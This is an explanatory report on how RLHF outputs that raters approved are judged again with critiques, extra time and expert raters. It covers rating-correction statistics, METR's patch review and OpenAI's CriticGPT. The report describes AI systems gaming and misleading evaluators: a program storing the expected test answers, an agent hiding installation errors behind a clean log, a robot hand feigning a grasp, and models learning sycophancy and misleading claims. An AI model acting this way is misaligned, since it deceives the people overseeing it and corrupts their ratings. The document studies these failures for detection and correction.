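# Judging highly rated AI outputs again with critiques, more time and expert raters

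## Why highly rated answers are judged a second time

AI developers commonly train language models by having people rate outputs and then shifting the model toward the kind of output that earned high ratings. An output from such a model may score well because it is good, because the automatic scorer that stands in for people during training made a mistake, or because people overlooked a flaw. One way to find out is to have people judge high-scoring outputs again under stronger conditions, such as with more time or with expert raters, and compare the approval rates from the two rounds.

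### From ratings to training

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In an early demonstration, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and picked whichever came closer to a backflip. After about 900 picks, which took the person less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip, though nobody had written a definition of one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used the method to train models to summarise Reddit posts. Their procedure has three steps.

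1. Raters read a post and two summaries of it, and pick the better summary.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those picks. It gives each summary a number *r*, and training adjusts the numbers so that the predicted chance of a rater preferring summary A to summary B is σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ is a function that converts any difference into a probability between 0 and 1.
3. The summarising model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the summarising model to raise the score. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model keeps the new summaries close to the kind of text that the reward model saw in step 2.

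People take part only in the first step. Having them score every output in the third step would cost too much, so the reward model scores them instead.

### Correctness, human rating and training reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that people tend to conflate when they say "reward". Correctness, R\*, is what the developer wants from the output. The human rating, R<sup>human</sup>, is the judgment of one person with limited time. The training reward, R<sup>train</sup>, is a cheap automatic substitute for the human rating, typically the score from a reward model.

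A program meant to return the largest number in a list might keep a running maximum that starts at zero. It returns 7 for the list 3, 7, 5 and 10 for the list 10, 2, so a rater who tries only those two lists approves it. But for the list −4, −2 it returns 0, which is not in the list.

Wen and colleagues based the training reward for their programming task on how raters test programs. In a pilot study, raters tried an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The training reward was therefore 1 for any program that passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, while a program counted as correct only if it passed every test, about 34 per problem. The reward correlated with human ratings at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between human raters. Correctness correlated with human ratings at only 0.49.

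A program that contains only stored answers to the two tests the scorer runs would earn the full training reward, but a rater who opened the file would reject it immediately.

| Program | Correctness | Human rating | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on every list | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Starts its maximum at zero | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stores the two expected answers | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three programs look the same to the training process. What separates them is where the training reward and correctness part company, and a line of arithmetic makes this visible:

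R<sup>train</sup> − R\* = (R<sup>train</sup> − R<sup>human</sup>) + (R<sup>human</sup> − R\*)

For the program with stored answers, the scorer's score differs from the rater's (1 − 0), and the rater is right (0 − 0). This is reward-model error, a high score for an output that people reject when they look at it. For the program that starts at zero, the two scores match (1 − 1), but the rater is wrong (1 − 0). This is human misjudgment, in which people approve an output that has a real flaw. The scorer in this example is a fixed check, not a trained model, but the same distinction applies to both.

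### When the scorer is wrong

Stiennon and colleagues deliberately produced reward-model error by training a series of summarisers against one early version of their reward model, each with more optimisation than the last. They asked raters to compare the results with summaries written by the people who wrote the posts. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the raters' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two moved in opposite directions.

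An over-optimised summariser wrote "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" for a tenant whose fridge had been broken for a month, and continued in the same style. Its summaries of posts about a roommate's rent and a password left saved on a work computer reuse much of the same wording. Anyone can reject these summaries at first reading, without expert knowledge. The reward model had limited capacity and was trained on a fairly small set of comparisons covering a narrow range of summaries, so its scores for text this strange carried little information.

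The same project also measured a milder error. When someone improved a summary and made it shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time. The largest of the main reward models scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, because its scores favoured longer summaries.

A fairly direct remedy for errors of this sort is to show people the new outputs, collect fresh ratings and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this cycle in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Over-optimisation tended to shrink with each round, with most of the benefit coming by the third, but a small amount remained under every design they tried. Retraining on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked best. However, their models were small, and a larger reward model replaced the human raters, with its judgments treated as correct. The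 experiment therefore measured how closely the retrained reward model matched its rater, but couldn't test the effect of human misjudgment.

### When the raters are wrong

Retraining the reward model would not correct a high score for the program that starts its maximum at zero. Raters approve that program, so even a reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would score it highly. A thousand more ratings collected in the same way would only support that score.

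Stiennon and colleagues report that an earlier summarisation project produced summaries that its raters considered good but its researchers considered fairly poor. Training a model to imitate those raters more closely would not have closed the gap. Stiennon's team worked on improving the ratings by giving raters detailed instructions, answering their questions in a shared chat room and sending them regular feedback. Their raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

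Left alone, a mistake that raters share can grow during training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's false belief. Raters do seem to lean that way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people are more likely to prefer responses that match a user's views. Shapira and colleagues show that under light optimisation the change in how often the model agrees is approximately

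β · Cov(A, *r*)

Here A is 1 if a response agrees with the false belief and 0 if it does not, *r* is the learned reward, β is the strength of optimisation, and the covariance is taken over the responses the model would give before this training. The covariance is positive exactly when agreeing responses earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. If the raters' preference for agreement causes that difference, training makes the model agree more often. The effect nearly disappears if the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, because training then has few agreeing responses to select.

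According to Shapira and colleagues, when a reward from an objective checker, such as a set of unit tests, favors bad outputs, someone specified the checker badly and should fix it. When the reward comes from people's preferences, they call this bias "a statistical footprint of the feedback distribution", and a more accurate reward model reproduces it more accurately.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that developers can subtract from the reward, which counteracts the raters' bias without any new ratings. But developers have to know about the bias before they can correct for it. To find mistakes that nobody has identified yet, somebody has to re-examine the outputs that raters approved.

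### Raters who see only part of what happened

There are theoretical reasons to expect even careful raters to misjudge AI outputs. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider a rater who reasons sensibly but sees only some of the evidence. In their example, an AI agent installs software on a user's computer, and the rater sees only the log. The agent can discard error messages during the installation, so that a failed attempt leaves the same clean log as no attempt. If the rater thinks a clean log is unlikely enough to conceal a failure, they rate it higher than a log with an error, and training teaches the agent to hide its errors.

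The general argument is short. Let J be the true average value of what an agent does, and J<sub>obs</sub> the average value that the rater would estimate from what is visible. RLHF that treats the ratings as though the rater had seen everything will, given unlimited comparisons, favour the agent with the highest J<sub>obs</sub>. Write E<sup>+</sup> for the average amount by which the rater overestimates the agent's work and E<sup>−</sup> for the average amount by which the rater underestimates it. Then

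J<sub>obs</sub> − J = E<sup>+</sup> − E<sup>−</sup>

If the agent that looks best is not the one that is best, choosing it over the best agent raises J<sub>obs</sub> and lowers J. The difference J<sub>obs</sub> − J equals overestimation minus underestimation, so either overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall. Lang and colleagues call the rise in overestimation deceptive inflation. It requires only selection for good appearances, not intent to deceive. They call the fall in underestimation overjustification, in which the agent gives up some real value to display its merits. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next week's.

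This result applies to idealised training and assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. It doesn't estimate how often the problem arises. Lang and colleagues also note that the problem vanishes in the unrealistic case where the rater already knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly from that knowledge. How strongly the incentive affects models trained with ordinary RLHF is a disputed empirical question. Wen and colleagues report that RLHF made models better at misleading raters who worked under time limits, while ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* accepts that the incentive exists but attributes much of that result to faults in the training set-up.

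### Four ways to strengthen a judgment

Raters had a partial view of this kind in OpenAI's 2017 work. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which let raters judge depth. In this report, a rating based on the original picture is an ordinary judgment, the kind developers normally collect, and a rating of the same behaviour with the lines added is an enhanced judgment.

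Critiques, time, expertise and tools can each strengthen a judgment, and each can bring out something that the others may miss.

A critique is a written claim that an answer has a specific flaw, and an AI model can write one. It helps most when a rater would recognise the flaw once it was pointed out but has no reason to look for it. For the program above, the critique might read "returns 0 if every number is negative", which the rater can check in seconds. Extra time alone might never have revealed this flaw, because a rater who does not think of negative numbers can keep testing only positive ones.

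With more time, raters find flaws that take effort but no special insight to spot, such as a claim near the end of a long report that contradicts its opening pages. Since nobody has suggested a fault to them, they cannot have changed their verdict because of a persuasive but mistaken comment.

Expertise matters for errors that a layperson would miss even with unlimited time. To a layperson, an answer with the wrong drug dose looks the same as one with the right dose. A critique could point out the error, but a lay rater would have to trust the critique, while an expert could check it.

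Tools let a rater find facts missing from what they were shown, by running a program, opening a cited source or inspecting the computer that produced a log. In the installation example, even a patient expert who reads only the clean log cannot tell a hidden failure from an installation the agent never attempted. A record of the commands the agent ran would show which happened.

In practice, critiques, extra time and expert raters overlap, since experts bring their own tools and critiques take time to read. Wen and colleagues list several aids to judgment, including critiques, automatically generated tests, debates between models and dividing a task into parts. They observe that most studies of such aids have not evaluated them on subtle, misleading errors, so it is uncertain how well they work on the hardest cases. They also say that what researchers record as correct is typically the verdict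 of experts working without a time limit, sometimes several of them together. Even that verdict can be wrong, for example by rejecting a sound output.

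## How to read a fall in approval

Suppose people approve 1,000 high-scoring outputs, and a second group of raters, working with critiques, rejects 160 of them. The first group may have missed flaws in those 160. But critiques can be wrong and may have misled the second group, which might also have rejected some of the outputs even without critiques. The two approval rates alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

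### Five steps and four outcomes

Researchers can run the test as follows.

1. Generate outputs with the trained model and select those that the reward model scores highly.
2. Ask people to rate the selected outputs under ordinary conditions.
3. Keep the outputs that these people approve.
4. Ask other people to judge the kept outputs under enhanced conditions and to name the flaw behind every rejection.
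5. Check whether each named flaw is real and matters, for example by running the program or opening the cited source.

Step 2 is needed because the reward model only imitates people's ratings, and nobody has looked at these outputs themselves. Some may resemble the garbled fridge summary, which any rater would reject on sight. If the first people to see such a summary also have a critique of it, the critique will appear to have caused their rejection.

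| Ordinary judgment | Enhanced judgment | Claimed flaw | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Not collected | None | Reward-model error |
| Approved | Rejected | Real | Human misjudgment |
| Approved | Rejected | Absent or trivial | Misled rater, and so a false downgrade |
| Approved | Approved | None that the rater accepted | Sound output, or a flaw that both judgments missed |

Readers cannot tell from the ratings alone whether an output in the last row is sound. It may have passed twice because neither rater saw the evidence of a fault, as with the failed installation that had a clean log.

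The other rows need care too. A single rater will sometimes reject a good output by mistake, which inflates the count of reward-model errors. Several ratings per output would reduce this. A critique may also claim an imaginary bug in a program that has a different, real one. A rater who believes the critique is right to reject the program but does so for the wrong reason, so whoever carries out step 5 should inspect the whole output as well as the claim.

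### Why approval falls on any second rating

A rating depends partly on the output and partly on chance, such as who rated it and which inputs they tried. Step 3 keeps outputs that passed by luck along with those that passed on merit. The luck does not carry over to the next rater, so approval falls. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

If 1,000 borderline outputs each have a 70% chance of approval from any rater, the first raters approve about 700. A second set of raters then approves about 490 of those 700. Approval of those 700 has fallen from 100% to about 70%, although neither the outputs nor the rating conditions have changed.

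Step 1 has a similar effect on the reward model's scores. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, its true value will on average be lower than the estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. If three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85. With 16 such options it will average about 1.77, so the overestimate grows with the number of options. The effect is also called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the prize.

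How much of a high score survives a second measurement depends on how noisy the scores are. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard model in which both the true values and the errors follow bell curves. The best-scoring candidate's expected true lead over the average candidate is then

true lead = measured lead × V<sub>true</sub> / (V<sub>true</sub> + V<sub>error</sub>)

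where V<sub>true</sub> is the variance of the candidates' true values and V<sub>error</sub> the variance of the errors that differ from one candidate to the next. If the two variances are equal, half of the lead is an illusion.

Hu and Tang studied language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test items. With 16 items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on that set than on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. These runs reused the same items every round, so the overstatement reflects many selections. Measuring the gain on 64 items not used for selection removed the average bias, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Hu and Tang describe reward-model over-optimisation as the corresponding phenomenon in RLHF.

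Human ratings are noisy enough for this to matter. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in only 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They chose the same answer again 74% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in two widely used collections of ratings, the same person sometimes scored very similar exchanges at least 15 points apart. A second rater adds disagreement between people to each person's own inconsistency.

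### Plain re-rating

Researchers can measure how far approval would fall without critiques, extra time or expert raters by having a second person rate the approved outputs under the original conditions. This control is called plain re-rating. It works best if researchers assign outputs at random to plain or enhanced re-rating and tell neither group of raters that the outputs were already approved. Raters who know they are giving a second opinion may look harder for faults, which would lower approval even without critiques.

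*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) included a control without critiques. When an AI critique claimed a problem in a ChatGPT answer that a first rater had called flawless, raters marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% in a replication without critiques. This difference suggests that critiques changed raters' verdicts, but it doesn't show how many of the changed verdicts were right.

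### Counting justified and false downgrades

Let q be the share of approved outputs that have a real flaw. On the second judgment, raters downgrade a flawed output with probability s and a sound one with probability f. Flawed outputs that lose approval then make up q·s of the total, and sound outputs that lose approval make up (1 − q)·f. The share of outputs downgraded, D, is the sum:

D = q·s + (1 − q)·f

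Researchers observe D but want to know q. Rearranging gives D = f + q·(s − f), and therefore

q = (D − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. A flawed output corresponds to a sick patient, a downgrade to a positive test, s to the test's sensitivity, and 1 − f to its specificity. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the same correction for AI models that grade other models' outputs.

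To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose that 100 of 1,000 approved outputs are flawed. Raters with critiques downgrade 70% of the flawed outputs and 10% of the sound ones. In plain re-rating, raters downgrade 20% of the flawed outputs and 4% of the sound ones.

| | Plain re-rating | With critiques | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs downgraded (of 100) | 20 | 70 | 50 |
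| Sound outputs downgraded (of 900) | 36 | 90 | 54 |
| All downgrades (of 1,000) | 56 | 160 | 104 |

With critiques, raters downgrade 160 outputs, and 90 of those downgrades are mistakes. They wrongly downgrade only one sound output in ten, but there are nine times as many sound outputs as flawed ones. The share of downgrades that are justified is q·s / D = 70/160, or 44%. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the equivalent formula for the share of positive test results that come from patients who have the disease.

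It is tempting to subtract the control and conclude that critiques exposed 104 flaws. In fact they exposed 50. The other 54 extra downgrades are sound outputs. Writing the subtraction out shows why, with subscripts for the critique and plain conditions:

D<sub>critique</sub> − D<sub>plain</sub> = q·(s<sub>critique</sub> − s<sub>plain</sub>) + (1 − q)·(f<sub>critique</sub> − f<sub>plain</sub>)

Subtracting the fall in approval under plain re-rating from the fall under re-rating with critiques corrects for mistakes that raters would make anyway, but not for mistakes that the critiques cause, because those occur only in the critique condition.

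When flaws are rarer, sound outputs make up a larger share of the downgrades. If only 20 of the 1,000 outputs were flawed, raters with critiques would downgrade 14 flawed outputs and 98 sound ones, 112 in all. There would be 80% fewer flawed outputs than before, but only 30% fewer downgrades. Approval can therefore fall by a large amount even when almost all the outputs are sound.

Step 5 partly solves this problem. If someone checks all 160 downgrades and finds 70 real flaws, at least 7% of the approved outputs are flawed, whatever the value of f. But another 30 flaws remain undetected among the outputs that passed twice, and estimating their number requires knowing s.

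### Where the error rates come from

With s = 0.7 and f = 0.1, the formula gives (0.16 − 0.10) / (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.1, the correct share of flawed outputs. Plain re-rating gives the same answer, (0.056 − 0.04) / (0.2 − 0.04) = 0.1, but less reliably. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the standard error of the estimate when s and f are known exactly. For n outputs it is

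√(D·(1 − D) / n) / (s − f)

For the 1,000 outputs, this is 1.9 percentage points with critiques and 4.5 with plain re-rating. Critiques cause more false downgrades in this example, but they give a better estimate because they widen the difference between s and f. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this difference is small. If s equals f, raters downgrade flawed and sound outputs equally often, so D contains no information about q.

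In practice, researchers rarely know either rate, and a bad guess can badly distort the estimate. If someone assumed that critiques mislead raters no more than plain re-rating does, they would use f = 0.04 and estimate that 18% of the approved outputs were flawed, nearly twice the true share.

The alternative is to estimate the rates from outputs whose quality is already known, but this takes a fair number of them. In a health survey in East Africa described by Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate study estimated the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%, and correcting for these figures reduced the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. But the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of this uncertainty came from the specificity figure, which was based on only 32 people without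 HIV, one of whom tested positive. An estimate of f from 32 sound outputs in a re-rating study would be uncertain for the same reason.

Sometimes the correction gives an impossible answer. If raters downgrade 8% of outputs but f is supposedly 10%, then q is negative, and either the sample is misleading or f is wrong. A downgrade rate of zero is no more helpful. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that detected only about a fifth of known problem patterns in AI agents handling transactions and flagged nothing in one batch. Reweighting can't recover the true rate of problems from zero flags, so the lack of flags is poor evidence that the batch was clean.

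Error rates measured on one set of outputs must also hold for the outputs under study. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a model's error rates on 164 pairs of review comments and applied them to 65,704 pairs. As the study acknowledges, this works only if the rates are constant across the whole set. Researchers often measure s on flaws that people planted, and McAleese and colleagues caution that the bugs their contractors inserted differ considerably from the errors models make naturally.

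### A control for strict reviewers

One way to measure f is to include outputs that have already proved acceptable and see how many the stricter raters reject. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) has a control of this kind. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, took AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues from open-source software projects that uses automated tests to decide whether a patch is correct. Four maintainers, who decide what code enters such projects, reviewed 296 of the AI patches for three projects. METR's main analysis excluded the 31 patches that had failed the tests.

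The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They did not know who had written each patch or that the human ones had been accepted. METR asked them to review as they normally would, but without automated checks and ignoring whether a patch came with its own tests.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. This correction reduced the average gap between the models' scores on the automated tests and their scores with the maintainers from 34.9 to 24.2 percentage points. Without the human patches, METR would have overstated the gap. Even with the correction, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

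Dividing by 0.68 is the Rogan–Gladen correction with s = 1 and f = 0.32. This assumes the maintainers reject every unacceptable patch and 32% of acceptable ones. For the model with 34% accepted, D is 0.66, so the corrected share of unacceptable patches is (0.66 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.5, and the model's corrected score is 50%. METR's choice of s favours the models. If the maintainers accepted one in ten unacceptable patches, s would be 0.9 and this model's corrected score would drop to 41%.

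The value of f is less certain. With only 47 human patches, the 95% range around 68% is roughly 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the model's corrected score would vary from 42% to 62%. METR also notes that maintainers might have recognised patches that were already in their projects. If so, they may have been more lenient with the human patches than with equally good AI ones, and the correction would be too small.

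The maintainers judged the human patches to be about 90% of the way to acceptance on average, so many of the rejected ones probably needed only small changes. METR therefore repeated the analysis, counting a patch as successful if a maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to acceptance. The models' scores were still about half their test scores. METR also found no sign that maintainers became harsher after seeing several attempts at the same issue.

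Automated tests gave the first approval in this study, so a maintainer's rejection is evidence of a failure in the tests. Such a failure is closer to reward-model error than to human misjudgment. Some rejected patches did not fix the issue or broke other code. Maintainers rejected others for poor code quality, such as verbosity or ignoring the project's conventions, which tests of a program's behaviour do not measure. To detect human misjudgment, the study would have needed ordinary reviewers to approve the patches before the maintainers saw them.

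### Did training cause the misjudgment?

Models make mistakes before RLHF too, and people miss some of them. So a confirmed flaw that people missed does not show that training taught the model to exploit their weaknesses. To show that training made a difference, researchers need to compare outputs from the same model before and after it.

Approval rates alone can't show whether a model has improved, because approval also rises when the model's errors become more convincing. Suppose raters approve 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and half of the model's answers are correct. Overall approval is 65%. If training raises the share of correct answers to 60%, approval rises to 70%. But approval would also rise to 70% if the share of correct answers stayed at half and the wrong answers became convincing enough that raters approved 50% of them.

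The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct, separates these two cases, but it can mislead in another way. For example, a model might give 100 wrong answers before training. Raters accept 10% of the 50 with obvious errors and 70% of the 50 with subtle errors, so the false positive rate is 40%. If training corrects all the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, the rate rises to 70%, although no wrong answer has become more persuasive.

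Wen and colleagues guarded against this by calculating the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Raters did not know which version had produced an answer, and none judged the same question twice, since seeing it again might have made the error easier to spot. This comparison counts all wrong answers equally, so it cannot rule out a change in how serious the errors are.

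Researchers who use the Rogan–Gladen correction here should measure s separately for each version of the model. If training makes flaws harder to notice, s falls, and a value measured on earlier outputs will hide the change they are looking for. In the invented example, suppose training raises the share of flawed outputs from 10% to 15% but lowers s from 0.7 to 0.4. Raters with critiques would then downgrade 14.5% of the outputs, slightly fewer than before. With the old value of s, the correction would estimate that only 7.5% of outputs are flawed, so the model would appear to have improved when it had got worse.

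*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model's claims before and after RLHF while holding the facts fixed. When the truth was negative, the share of responses that made an explicitly positive claim rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the truth was unknown, it rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. These figures measure a change in what the model asserted, but only human ratings can show whether people believed the false claims.

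Even a well-matched comparison tests only the training that the researchers ran. ICLR Blogposts points out that in the question-answering experiments by Wen and colleagues, the reward model was not given the story behind the questions. It could reward an answer for sounding plausible but could not check it against the text. A rise in the false positive rate after such training may therefore reveal little about RLHF with a reward model that has access to the evidence.

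## ChatGPT answers rated flawless, reviewed again with AI critiques

In 2024 OpenAI ran something close to the five-step test on ChatGPT's training data. McAleese and colleagues took a large set of answers that a first rater had called "flawless" and sampled one critique of each from CriticGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to find bugs in code. If the critique claimed a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. The comparable figure in the replication without critiques was 6%.

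The experiment takes up one paragraph of a paper mostly about programming. McAleese and colleagues mention finding hundreds of errors but do not say how many answers they used or what share of those answers the critic flagged. They also do not report step 5 of the test, an independent check of the problems that contractors accepted.

### The critic chose which answers people reviewed

The 24% is a share of the answers that CriticGPT had flagged. The paper does not say that the 6% also came from flagged answers, and its wording suggests "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT can detect flaws, the answers it flagged contain more of them than the rest, so a second rater would mark down more of the flagged answers even without reading a critique.

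An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose 10% of all the "flawless" answers have a real flaw, but 25% of the flagged ones do. Suppose also that without critiques, second raters downgrade 42% of flawed answers and 2% of sound ones.

| | Share with a real flaw | Downgraded without a critique | Downgraded with a critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| All "flawless" answers | 10% | 6% | Not measured |
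| Flagged answers | 25% | 12% | 24% |

In this example, the critic's choice of answers accounts for 6 of the 18 percentage points between 6% and 24%, and reading the critiques accounts for the other 12. To separate the two effects in practice, researchers could use only flagged answers and randomize whether the second rater sees the critique.

A critic that picks out suspicious answers is useful to a company that wants to clean up its training data. McAleese and colleagues also tried ranking answers by how highly a reward model scored their critiques. Reviewing the top-ranked answers first made contractors more likely to find a problem and less likely to encounter an invented one. Contractors downgraded 24% of the flagged answers, but the share of all answers they downgraded depends on how many CriticGPT flagged. If it flagged a quarter, they downgraded 6% of the total. That is no more than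 plain re-rating found, although people would not have had to read the other three quarters. If it flagged half, they downgraded 12% of the total.

The two groups of contractors may also have answered different questions. Those with critiques reported whether a particular claim lowered the rating, while the others only rated the answer. Asking about a specific fault may draw attention to it, so part of the remaining difference could come from the form that contractors filled in.

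### How many of the downgrades were right

The correction formula, q = (D − f) / (s − f), gives the share of flagged answers with a real flaw, but it requires knowing how often contractors downgrade flawed answers (s) and sound ones (f). McAleese and colleagues measured neither rate, so the table assumes that s is 0.8 and tries several values of f.

| Sound answers downgraded (f) | Flagged answers with a real flaw (q) | Downgrades that are justified |
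|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 84% |
| 10% | 20% | 67% |
| 20% | 7% | 22% |
| 24% | 0% | 0% |

So the same 24% could mean contractors were mostly right or mostly wrong. If f doubles from 10% to 20%, the estimated share of flawed answers falls by two thirds.

f is likely to be higher here than in plain re-rating. Every sound answer in the flagged set came with a critique that was false or trivial, since the critic had claimed a problem in an answer that had no important one. The contractors were therefore shown an objection to answers in which a second rater working alone might have found nothing wrong.

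False critiques were probably harder to reject because most of the answers were not code. A contractor can often check a claim about a program by running it, but checking a claim that an essay misstates a historical debate may take research. Nearly all of CriticGPT's critique training was on code, and McAleese and colleagues present the result as evidence that the critic generalises beyond code. The result supports that conclusion only if most of the problems contractors accepted were real.

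OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the paper, acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing problems that the model has hallucinated. It does not report how often this happens, so f is above zero but otherwise unknown.

### How OpenAI built CriticGPT

CriticGPT belongs to the GPT-4 family and started from the same checkpoint as the ChatGPT models in the study. To train it, OpenAI needed people to tell good critiques from bad ones. This is hard with ordinary answers because many have no serious flaw and contractors struggle to verify obscure claims, so OpenAI paid contractors to plant flaws in answers.

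1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They check that an existing AI critic misses it in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI did not enforce this strictly.
2. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, three by AI models and one made from their own description. They score each on whether it catches the planted bug, misses other severe problems, includes petty complaints or invents problems, and they also give an overall rating.
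3. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the critic to raise the reward model's score.

CriticGPT is itself trained with RLHF, so a false critique can earn a high score if it convinces contractors. The planted bug offers some protection because contractors know at least one thing a good critique should mention, but it does not help them judge the critique's other claims. When several contractors rated the same critiques, they agreed much more often on whether a critique had caught the known bug than on questions such as whether it contained petty complaints.

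Critics trained only on unaltered code, without planted bugs, performed far worse in OpenAI's automated tests. This is probably because contractors disagreed more when comparing critiques of code with no known bug, which made the reward model worse.

### Finding more flaws means inventing more

One programming task in the paper was to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT found a real security hole in this check, which would also allow access to files in a folder with a similar name, such as /safedir-private. The same critique criticized the function for opening files only for reading, since users might want to write to them. McAleese and colleagues say that CriticGPT overstated the severity of the other problems it listed. A rater would have to accept the point about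 the folder and discount the rest.

They found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug and also more likely to include a false or petty complaint. To control this trade-off, they added a search that runs when the critic writes. Each comment in a critique is attached to a quoted passage of the answer. The search repeatedly forces the critic to quote another passage and comment on it, keeping the two most promising drafts after each round. Four rounds produce 28 candidate critiques, and the search picks the one with the highest value of

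reward-model score + *m* × number of quoted passages

A larger *m* favours longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, at which CriticGPT commented on an average of about two, three, four and five passages. They do not know which setting is best for collecting ratings, because collecting data and training a separate model at each one was too expensive.

The review of "flawless" answers used CriticGPT without the search. Without it, CriticGPT's claims are more often correct, but it misses more problems. On code with naturally occurring bugs, it could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT. With the search, it would probably have flagged more of the "flawless" answers, including more of the sound ones. The published figures don't show whether the 24% would have risen or fallen.

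### What people and critics caught in code

OpenAI compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look up manuals, and spent a median of about 50 minutes reviewing each example. They still caught substantially fewer planted bugs than CriticGPT, and also fewer than ordinary ChatGPT, which had no special training on planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that contractors wrote shorter reviews, followed by gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. For these bugs, having fairly generous time and being able to run code did not make up for not having a critique.

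Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs, but 63% of the time on code with natural bugs, which an earlier rater had caught. The natural bugs were easier to find and less severe.

The "flawless" review was meant to find naturally occurring flaws that the first rater had missed. Neither set of bugs closely resembles those flaws, because contractors had made the planted bugs and people had already spotted the natural ones. Such flaws could only come from answers like those in the "flawless" set, where nobody had established what was wrong.

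Contractors filtered out some false claims in a condition where they started with CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added any. The resulting critiques were more thorough than those contractors wrote alone. They contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own critiques, but more than those of unaided contractors. Contractors preferred them to unaided human critiques 60% of the time. This suggests that people reject a fair number of false criticisms when they edit a critique, though a rater who only has to adjust a score may look less closely.

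McAleese and colleagues also tested directly whether critiques make people's verdicts more accurate. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard competition problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Showing them a critique of each solution made no significant difference. The researchers suspect this is because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution to these problems, while the critic had only one attempt at finding the bug in a wrong one. They used an early critic without the search. Everyday ChatGPT answers are presumably easier to judge than competition code, so this result may not carry over to the "flawless" review, which also relied on a single critique per answer.

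### Bias from the critic

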